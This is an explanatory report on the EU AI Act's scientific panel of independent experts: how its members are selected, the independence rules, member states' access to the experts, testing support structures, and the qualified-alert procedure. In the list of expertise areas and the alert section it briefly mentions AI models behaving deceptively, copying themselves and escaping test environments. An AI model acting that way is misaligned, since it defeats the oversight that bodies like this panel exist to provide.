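# The EU AI Act's scientific panel, expert pool and AI testing support

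## Who enforces the AI Act and where outside experts come in

The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans certain practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and surgery, and places separate duties on companies that develop the most versatile AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for these models. National bodies called market surveillance authorities enforce it for most AI systems, meaning the finished products and services that people use.

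Both levels need people who can examine AI technically, and the Act offers outside help in three ways. It provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, gives member states the right to call on those experts, and requires the Commission to designate bodies, called testing support structures, to test AI systems and advise enforcers.

### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The language model underneath OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, write software or summarise a contract, and other firms build their own services on it. ChatGPT itself, with its interface and safeguards, is an AI system.

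A provider is a company or body that develops an AI model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work. When an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the employer is the deployer and the firm that developed and sells the software is the provider.

Screening software of this kind is also a high-risk system under the Act, so it must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting for recruitment, credit scoring for loans and AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that are classed as high-risk, including hiring. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. The distinction between the two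 annexes matters mainly because their duties now start eight months apart.

The term "systemic risk" applies only to general-purpose models. It means a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable of them and significantly affects the EU market. For example, a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a November 2026 discussion that also covered other possible systemic risks, namely cyber risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

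Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision. The criteria for such a decision include the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values), the size of the training data and the number of registered users, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Providers of models in the class must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

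Legal scholars Novelli, Hacker and colleagues wrote in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024) that the compute threshold was quickly becoming outdated because smaller models were growing more capable. They expected providers to contest decisions about models below it, possibly as far as the EU's Court of Justice. If they are right, classification, one of the matters on which the panel advises, will depend less on training compute and more on technical judgement.

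### The division between the AI Office and national authorities

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use its powers to request information from providers, evaluate their models and request corrective measures. Its technical staff is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported a few days before that date that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

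Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. These national bodies check AI systems on their markets and can order providers to correct or withdraw them. Each member state decides which body takes this role. Novelli and colleagues compared three designs: a new agency, an existing agency with an added mandate, and a "competence center" of AI specialists inside an authority that already has some experience. They preferred the competence center but expected its technical posts to be hard to fill. In Germany, their worked example, the information security office lacked regulatory breadth despite its technical expertise, and the network regulator, which had that breadth, possibly lacked AI expertise.

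Supervision of a single product can be split. Suppose a small recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on OpenAI's model. The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises the tool and the employers who use it. A national inspector may then have to judge a system without having jurisdiction over its most important component. Outside expertise would be most useful in cases like this.

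### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

In July 2026 the EU changed the division through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Office already had powers over a system whose provider had also developed the model underneath. The amended Article 75, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, makes the AI Office exclusively competent for these systems and adds two groups to them:

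- systems built on a general-purpose model where the two developers are different companies in the same corporate group;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company has developed both the model and the system. This exception covers AI related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. It does not apply to systems on the very large platforms.

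Deployers also stay under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's corporate group. If OpenAI sold a CV-sorting tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and the employers who used the tool would still answer to their national authority.

For the systems it has taken over, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can inspect business premises, impose fines, and order a company to give access to a system and explain it. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority concerned. A national authority that suspects an infringement can no longer pursue the provider itself. Instead, it sends a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

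The change takes some of the hardest systems to examine, including the large model developers' chatbots, away from national authorities. It also gives the AI Office more work that needs scarce specialists. Legislators recognised this problem and added a paragraph to Article 64 saying that the AI Office is to have adequate resources, along with a recital calling for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither provision changes the EU's budgetary procedure, so neither guarantees a set budget or number of posts. The AI Office may also appoint external experts and auditors for its work on these systems. It may borrow staff from national authorities if they agree, so those authorities could end up lending it technical staff while also asking for help.

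### The three sources of help

Article 68 provides for the scientific panel, which mainly advises the AI Office on the risks and classification of general-purpose models and on methods for evaluating them. The panel can also warn the AI Office about a particular model by issuing a qualified alert, and support market surveillance authorities that ask for help.

Article 69 lets member states call on the panel's experts to support their own enforcement. Member states may have to pay for this, at the rate that applies to the Commission. Paragraph 3 of *Article 69, EU AI Act* requires the Commission to help them get timely access to the experts and to organise the experts' work efficiently alongside that of the testing support structures.

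Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure for AI. The structure carries out tasks listed in the EU's general law on product surveillance. It must also give independent technical or scientific advice on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 84* page.

| Source of help | Who may ask | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The panel (Article 68) | The AI Office | Advice on general-purpose models and on enforcing the rules for them |
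| The panel (Article 68) | A market surveillance authority | Help with its market surveillance activities |
| The panel's experts (Article 69) | A member state | Support for its own enforcement of the Act |
| A testing support structure (Article 84) | The AI Board, the Commission or a market surveillance authority | Independent technical or scientific advice |

Under Articles 68 and 69, the AI Office and national authorities draw on the same experts. An expert who spends a month on a national authority's case is unavailable to the AI Office for that month. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel regulation, has the AI Office weigh each authority's request against the panel's capacity and the need to keep experts within reach of all member states. The AI Office therefore decides on access to a pool it also uses.

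The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, give the panel and the testing structures different purposes. Under Recital 151, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, the panel is meant in particular to support the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models; strengthening national capacities comes second. Recital 152, reproduced in the firm's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, concerns AI systems and member states' capacities from its first line. On paper, then, the testing structures fit the daily work of national authorities more closely than the panel does.

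### The panel, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum

Two other bodies advise on the Act, and their names are easy to confuse with the panel's. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states. It discusses how governments apply the Act, and the Commission must consult it on the number of experts on the panel. Ireland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes new rules, endorsed that day, under which the Board will elect its chair for two years.

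The Advisory Forum brings in outside interests. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) put its membership at 174, from academia, civil society and industry. Standardisation bodies and EU agencies such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA have a permanent role in it. One of the Forum's two co-chairs represents the members' commercial views and the other their non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

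Panel members, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity and represent neither a government nor an interest group. They may not work for an AI provider. Only the panel can issue a qualified alert, and only its members are in the pool of experts that member states can borrow. In 2024, before the panel or the Forum had any members, Novelli and colleagues proposed ways to remove redundancies among the EU-level bodies. In November 2026 the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke at meetings of both the Board and the Forum about how the three bodies could work together.

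### How the provisions became law and when they apply

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council, where national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and negotiators reached an informal agreement that December. The compromise text that member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 included the right to borrow experts as *Article 58c*, in almost the same words as the later Article 69. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced the paragraph on fees but did not change the right itself.

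| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices begin to apply |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the panel regulation |
| 16 June 2025 | The Commission opens its call for experts, with a deadline of 14 September |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 69 begins to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the panel's 60 members |
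| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin, and Article 84 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I |

The right in Article 69 to call upon the panel's experts has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Art. 69 AI Act* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. For the first ten months, however, the panel had no members.

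The last two dates in the table are postponements. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus gives late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Until December 2027, those authorities will mainly enforce the bans and the transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content, so heavy demand for help with high-risk systems is unlikely before then. The first panel, appointed for two years, will have about six months left to serve at that point, and its term will end before the duties for products begin.

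## Selecting the panel's sixty members and checking their independence

The Commission chose the panel's members through an open competition. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*, it published a draft of the panel regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November. It adopted the final version in March 2025 and accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September.

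### The open call

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of AI's effects, and independence from AI providers. Each applicant sent a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests, and could attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. Applications could be in any official EU language, but the panel generally works in English.

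After consulting the AI Board, the European Commission set the panel's size at 60 members, the most that its panel regulation allows. It must set the number again for each later term, based on the expected workload and the expertise needed. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Commission can renew a member's two-year term.

Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

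- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, for example through red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- methods for identifying, estimating and modelling risks;
- technical safeguards, such as safety training, filters and watermarks for AI-generated content;
- risks from the misuse and deployment of models, including biological weapons, mass manipulation and discrimination;
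- cyber offence, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws;
- security at the providers, including protection against theft of a model;
- emergent risks, which arise from a model's own tendencies, such as deceptive behaviour, or from new abilities, such as copying itself;
- ways of measuring the computing power that providers use in training.

This list is narrower than Article 3 of the regulation behind it, which requires the Commission to consider expertise "pertaining to applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The call repeats most of the article's wording on expertise but omits that phrase. It includes fundamental rights as something to assess in general-purpose models, and none of its eight areas is a field of application such as medicine, hiring or credit.

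The Commission said it focused on general-purpose models because the rules on them were about to start applying, in August 2025. The regulation leaves room for this choice, since it includes the words "as appropriate" and lets each call set its own selection criteria. But specialists in medical software or recruitment tools, whose help national authorities might want, had little reason to apply unless they also worked on general-purpose models. The Commission could widen the criteria in its next call, for the term that starts in mid-2028.

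### The wait for appointments

The Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight and a half months after the call closed and two months before its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), gave no reason for the time taken.

AI Office staff had to assess the applications, check public information such as publications for possible conflicts of interest, and make sure the final selection met rules on nationality and gender. Some of this work was bound to be slow, but it does not obviously require most of a year.

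The call for the Advisory Forum also closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the Forum's members on the same day as the panel's. It chose them from more than 700 applications. During the selection, a group of civil society organisations complained to the head of the AI Office in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that they had asked several times about the timeline without getting sufficient information. The letter was not about the panel, but because both selections were delayed, a shared cause inside the AI Office is at least as likely an explanation for the panel's delay as trouble finding 60 suitable experts.

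### The nationality rules and the published list

The panel regulation requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of the 27 EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The last three belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market beyond the EU. Each of these 30 countries should have one to three nationals on the panel, provided that suitable candidates apply and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs.

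Four-fifths of the panel's 60 seats is 48, which leaves at most 12 for nationals of countries outside the EEA, including Switzerland. The count below comes from the European Commission's published list of members' names and nationalities.

| Nationality | Rule for a panel of 60 | Members appointed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states | One to three from each | 47, with all 27 states represented |
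| Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | One to three from each | 2: one Icelander and one Norwegian |
| EU and EEA together | At least 48 | 49 |
| All other countries | At most 12 | 11 |

Seven member states have the maximum of three members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Six have two and the other 14 have one. Of the 11 members from elsewhere, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

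Nobody on the list is from Liechtenstein, which the rule allows if no suitable candidate from the country applied. The panel has only one more European than the four-fifths minimum requires, so the Commission has little freedom in choosing replacements when members leave. If it replaced two departing Europeans with experts from outside the EEA, the European share would fall below the minimum.

The quotas depend on nationality, not on where a person works. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count towards the 11 outsiders because they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese nationals. The University of Cambridge lists one Irish, one Italian and one Spanish panel member among the academics at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. These three count as Europeans, although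 their university is in the UK, which has left the EU. A national authority therefore cannot assume that a panel member with its country's nationality works there or knows its institutions.

When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. The regulation sets no gender quota.

### The members, the chair and the reserve list

Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission. The others come from public-sector bodies, independent research organisations and civil society. The best-known member is probably the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) announced the appointment of its research scientist Mantas Mazeika, who holds one of Lithuania's two places.

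Some members already knew one another's work well. Ten of the 60 are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Five have worked at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge: the three current academics, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who were there earlier. Such overlap is normal in a small research field. It may help the panel agree on methods quickly, but it may also make the members' views less independent.

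The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the Cambridge academics. At the start of each term, the members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian member, as vice-chair. Uuk (2026) gave them those titles in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* when describing an Advisory Forum meeting in November. The regulation allows each of them one further term in the post. The chair has some influence over who does the panel's work because the Commission must consult the chair before assigning members to a task.

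Candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat go on a reserve list, valid until the panel's term ends. The Commission may dismiss a member who stops meeting the independence rules or breaches confidentiality. It may replace a member who resigns or is dismissed with someone from the list, and can open a new call where necessary. The replacement serves only for the rest of the term. The regulation uses the reserve list only to fill empty seats, so the experts on it do not provide extra help when the panel is busy.

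### The independence test

Article 68 of the AI Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Article 10 of the panel regulation specifies that, throughout the term, a member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", with the qualification "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

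The qualification can be read in two ways. It may only explain why jobs and contracts matter, in which case any contract with a provider disqualifies an expert, or it may limit the rule to contracts that could sway an expert's judgement. The second reading is easier to apply, because anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, and banning all such customers would exclude many of the people who study these models.

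The call's wording is stricter. It omits the qualification, and its ban starts when a person applies. Read literally, it would bar the ChatGPT subscriber. The Commission can hardly have meant that, so in practice someone must still decide which contracts matter.

The word "provider" causes a similar difficulty, because the test covers providers of any AI system as well as the large model developers. A university that markets an AI tool under its own name can be a provider, so a strict ban on providers' employees would exclude academics with no connection to the tool, even though most of the panel comes from academia.

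### What members must declare

Applicants also had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission rejected in advance any application with an incomplete form. Most of the questions look back five years:

- jobs, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts at organisations with an interest in the panel's field;
- a part in such an organisation's internal decisions or its scientific advisory body;
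- research support that the applicant, or the applicant's research institution, received from such an organisation;
- expert opinions, testimony or advocacy in the field.

The form also covers current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, shares carrying at least 5% of a company's votes, and patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect. Applicants must disclose relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, children and parents, as well as anything else that could appear to undermine the applicant's independence. Members must update the form whenever their circumstances change.

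Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, meaning that it may compromise the person's ability to act independently or that others may reasonably think so. If they find a conflict, the Commission can refuse the appointment or appoint the person with restrictions, such as barring them from drafting an opinion or from taking part in a discussion and the vote that follows.

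The Commission must publish each member's CV and declaration, and it offers the biographies and declarations together in one PDF. But the regulation does not require it to publish its assessment of a declared interest or any restriction it has imposed. A reader who finds a research grant in a declaration may not be able to tell whether the Commission judged it harmless or barred the member from certain work.

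### Applying the rules to difficult cases

An expert's employer may test models under contract for the companies that develop them. On a literal reading, Article 10 does not exclude this expert, because the contract is with the employer, which is not a provider unless it also markets an AI system. The expert must still declare the job, and the Commission could keep them away from tasks that involve the employer's clients. That would be enough for a task about a single model, but it would be a weaker safeguard when the panel advises on evaluation methods in general, because the employer could profit if the AI Office adopted the method it sells.

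An academic whose research a company funds passes the test if the university signed the funding agreement, because the academic then has no contract with the company. An academic who personally signed a consultancy agreement does have a contract, which could plausibly affect their judgement. Yet a laboratory may depend on a company's grant to the university far more than its director depends on a small consultancy fee. The declaration form partly addresses this problem because it covers support to the applicant's institution. The Commission then has to judge how much the money matters.

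Owning shares is neither employment nor, in the ordinary sense, a contract with the company, so a person with €50,000 of stock in an AI developer would pass the Article 10 test. They would still have to declare the holding, and the Commission could refuse to appoint them or exclude them from work on the company. A holding worth €9,000 falls below the threshold for the form's question on investments, but the last question, on any other relevant circumstances, might still cover it.

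Former employees of AI developers are eligible, and the Commission wanted some of their knowledge. Its announcement of the appointments listed industry and frontier AI among the members' areas of experience. A former employee must declare any job held in the past five years. Eligibility is less clear if the person still has a stock agreement or a duty of confidentiality towards the old employer, since either may be a continuing contract with a provider. The call's wording would exclude such a person, but under the regulation eligibility depends on whether the agreement could affect their independence. An agreement that restricts criticism of the company clearly could.

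### Objections to the 2024 draft

The draft regulation was much stricter about experts' financial interests. According to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and made "absence of conflict of interest" a selection criterion. Neither phrase appears in the final articles. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) described the change as a narrowing of the rule and noted that work for think tanks or rights holders does not expressly count against an expert.

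ICCL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had instead asked that any declared conflict make a candidate ineligible. It also noticed that one provision of the draft required experts to have no conflicts, which contradicted a recital under which the panel's organisers were to consider possible conflicts when assigning tasks. ICCL proposed changing the recital. The Commission kept the recital's reference to possible conflicts and dropped the requirement to have none. This removed the contradiction but left members' conflicts to be managed case by case.

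ICCL had explained its reasons about six weeks earlier in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, and that no official could manage conflicts of interest in these conditions. Its legal argument is harder to dismiss. A company that loses a case can challenge the decision by arguing that the experts behind it were not impartial, and ICCL cited a successful challenge from March 2024 in a pharmaceuticals case, *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. If a court found that a panel member had a stake in a rival developer, the AI Office could lose even if its case was technically sound.

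ICCL's position has two difficulties. First, the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", so legislators had accepted that some conflicts would need managing. Second, ICCL expected the Commission to find enough excellent academics without conflicts, but the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) described advanced expertise on AI risks as scarce worldwide. Both could be right about different fields. Specialists in discrimination law may rarely need a model developer's money, but people who test the most capable models often need access that only the developer can give.

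The Commission's approach gives it more experts to choose from but requires more decisions about individual members. Restrictions on members can also make it harder for the panel to issue a qualified alert, which needs the votes of a majority of its members. If several must abstain because of ties to the same company, an alert about that company's model becomes harder to adopt.

Other critics focused on who should sit on the panel. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society for computing, asked in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) for skills beyond the technical, such as law, ethics and behavioural science. AAE (2024), which represents European actuaries, found the draft too focused on general-purpose models but welcomed its mention of applied sectors and fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute wanted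 the regulation to name specific technical fields and ensure enough depth of expertise to evaluate advanced models.

| Request | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude anyone who declares a conflict | ICCL | Rejected; the Commission can appoint with restrictions |
| Publish declarations within two weeks | Future of Life Institute | Publication "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline |
| Name the technical fields required | Future of Life Institute | Not in the regulation, but the call names eight areas |
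| Include skills beyond the technical | ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee | Accepted; the regulation covers "sociotechnical" expertise and AI's impacts |
| Keep applied sectors and fundamental rights | AAE | Kept in the regulation, but the call omits the phrase |
| Define the panel's work before its size | ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee | Partly met; the cap of 60 stays, but workload decides the number each term |
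| Allow for scarce skills in the three-per-country limit | ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee | Partly met through a condition on coverage of expertise |
| Replace members through a new call, not a reserve list | Future of Life Institute | Partly met; a new call is possible "where necessary" |

It is unclear whether the panel can include more than three nationals of the same country. Under Article 3 of the regulation, the limit of three applies only if the panel can still cover the relevant expertise, which suggests that the Commission could appoint a fourth national with a rare skill. But under Recital 4, there should be no more than three "in any event". A recital cannot override an article, so the exception probably stands. The Commission did not need it in 2026, since no country has more than three members.

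The critics wanted different kinds of expertise on the panel, and the Commission partly met each request. The regulation includes the broad range of expertise that the actuaries and the computing society wanted. The call for applications, which determined who applied, is much closer to the Future of Life Institute's request for people who can evaluate advanced models.

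## Raising a qualified alert about a general-purpose model

Once the panel adopts a qualified alert and sends it to the AI Office, the Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its enforcement powers.

### The two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert when it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Meeting those conditions would classify the model as one with systemic risk and give its provider extra duties.

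"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel needs facts that point to a problem but does not have to prove it, because the AI Office can use its own powers to investigate. A rumour would not be enough, since every alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons.

The Act does not define a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", so the panel has to interpret the phrase. "Concrete" suggests a particular harm that could happen in a way the panel can describe. A model's ability to break into software that hospitals use would qualify, but a general worry that models are becoming more powerful would not. "Identifiable" suggests that the panel can name the model and the ability or fault that causes the risk. "At Union level" suggests harm across borders or to the EU as a whole, so a model that gives poor legal advice in one country would probably fall short.

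The Act's definition of systemic risk, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives some guidance on which harms count. It covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole that can spread at scale. Suitable evidence could include test results that other experts have repeated, reports of real incidents, or published research on a weakness in the model. The risk ground covers any general-purpose model, including one not classified as having systemic risk.

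A qualified alert may not cover a model that its developer is still testing. Whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment was an open question in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The doubt arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. If a version already on the market had the same weakness, the panel could avoid the problem by issuing the alert about that version.

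For the classification ground, Article 51 provides two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. One is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which experts can assess with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it exceeds the 10^25 computing threshold. *Article 51, EU AI Act* requires the Commission to change this threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, for example when better algorithms achieve more with less computing.

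A model also enters the class if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, users and training compute. The Commission may estimate the compute from other variables, such as the cost of training. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* adds the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The panel can therefore base its case on benchmark scores and reach, even when nobody outside the company knows how much compute the training used.

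The classification ground is partly circular if read literally. An alert is supposed to prompt a Commission decision, but that decision is one of the conditions in Article 51, so the model could not meet that condition beforehand. The clearer wording on the European Commission's *Recital 163* page resolves this, because the panel must suspect that a model meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification.

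This ground exists because classification otherwise depends heavily on providers, who must notify the Commission themselves if their model has high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way for the AI Office to learn of models that may belong in the class, in addition to its own monitoring. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three non-profit organisations complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about compute. An alert can start such a check, although the panel's members may have to rely on estimates.

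### Preparing an alert

Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office or permission from the Commission. For other tasks, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The European Commission's panel regulation does not specify whether the Commission must do the same for an alert that members start themselves, so they may have to organise the drafting informally.

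To gather evidence, they can test a publicly available model themselves and use any other information they have collected. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside parties, the chair may request one from the secretariat. The hearing's conclusions and the names of those taking part must be public, so a hearing suits a broad question, such as how to measure cyber risk, better than a discreet inquiry into one company. The Future of Life Institute wanted the regulation to require consulting civil society, academia and industry before every alert, but hearings are optional in the final version. The panel can also ask the AI Office to obtain documents from the provider if a third of its members agree.

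Article 90 requires an alert to contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.

The first item refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although many alerts would be meant to establish whether the model belongs in that class. The sensible reading is that the panel must give a contact for the provider of whichever model the alert concerns.

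### Counting the votes

The panel regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members" for an alert, so a full panel of 60 needs 31 votes in favour. The threshold depends on how many members the panel has, not on how many vote, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against.

A member who cannot vote because of a conflict of interest counts as a member, so the panel still needs 31 votes, but from fewer eligible voters. A vacancy can lower the number of votes needed, because an empty seat is not counted. If one person leaves, the panel has 59 members and needs 30 votes. If four leave, it has 56 and needs 29.

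| Situation | Members voting | Votes needed | Share of voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 members vote | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| Four seats are empty and everyone else votes | 56 | 29 | 52% |
| Six members have conflicts | 54 | 31 | 57% |
| Six have conflicts and ten more do not vote | 44 | 31 | 70% |
| Thirty members do not vote | 30 | 31 | Impossible |

Whether an alert passes could therefore depend as much on turnout as on the level of support among voters. If 70% of voters support an alert, it passes when 45 people vote and fails when 40 do. Conflicts of interest would have the greatest effect when the alert concerns a large developer with ties to many researchers, and that developer's model may also be the one that most needs examining.

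The panel's rules of procedure could make voting easier. The regulation requires these rules to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. A member on holiday, who counts against an alert in an ordinary vote, would then count in its favour. The panel probably could not adopt an alert this way, because the regulation requires a decision by a majority of members, and silence does not show that 31 members agree. The rules could safely provide for an urgent electronic vote, for example with a 48-hour deadline, but they could not lower the majority, which the regulation sets as a minimum.

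The panel's rules of procedure must be public, but the European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, does not include them. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention their adoption either, although the Advisory Forum and the AI Board had both approved their own rules the week before. There is therefore no public evidence that the panel has a silence procedure or an urgent route for alerts.

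### From transmission to the AI Office's decision

The AI Office must provide a secure interface through which the panel can send an alert with its evidence, and correct, modify or withdraw the alert. Corrections matter because experts outside a company may get facts wrong, and an uncorrected error could mislead the AI Office or unfairly damage the provider.

The regulation does not specify who can authorise these changes. A withdrawal or a change to the main argument should probably require a vote of the 60-member panel, since otherwise one member could undo or rewrite a majority decision, but correcting a date should not. Withdrawing an alert has limited effect once the AI Office has read it, because the Commission can continue to investigate without an alert.

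The AI Office has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert to process it. At any time before deciding, it can ask for more information, and the alert is then incomplete until the answer arrives. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the AI Office asks a question on 11 March and the panel replies on 20 March, the deadline moves from 15 March to 3 April. The regulation does not limit the number of requests.

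During this period the AI Office only has to decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, not finish an investigation. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which cannot block the decision. The secretariat then consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides against all such measures, it must close the alert.

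### What an alert can lead to

An alert has no direct legal effect on the provider, but according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the panel, it can lead the Commission to take any of the following steps.

| Step | Article | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | The provider has to supply documents or other information |
| Evaluation | 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints, examine the model |
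| Requested measures | 93 | The Commission asks the provider to deal with the problem, if necessary by taking the model off the market |
| Designation | 52 | The model joins the systemic-risk class and its provider takes on the extra duties |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. A model already classified as posing systemic risk needs no designation, and a convincing answer to an information request may make an evaluation unnecessary.

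The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a separate procedure for fines. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement of the Act. An alert could supply some of that evidence. The Commission cannot use this power against a dangerous model if the provider appears to have broken no rule.

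The rules on designation appear to contain a drafting mistake. Article 52(4), as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or following an alert under point (a) of Article 90(1), but point (a) covers risk and classification comes under point (b). The panel regulation also requires the AI Office to close an alert unless it launches measures under Articles 91 to 93. Designation falls under Article 52, so if the AI Office already had all the information it needed, it might formally have to close an alert about classification while the Commission designated the model.

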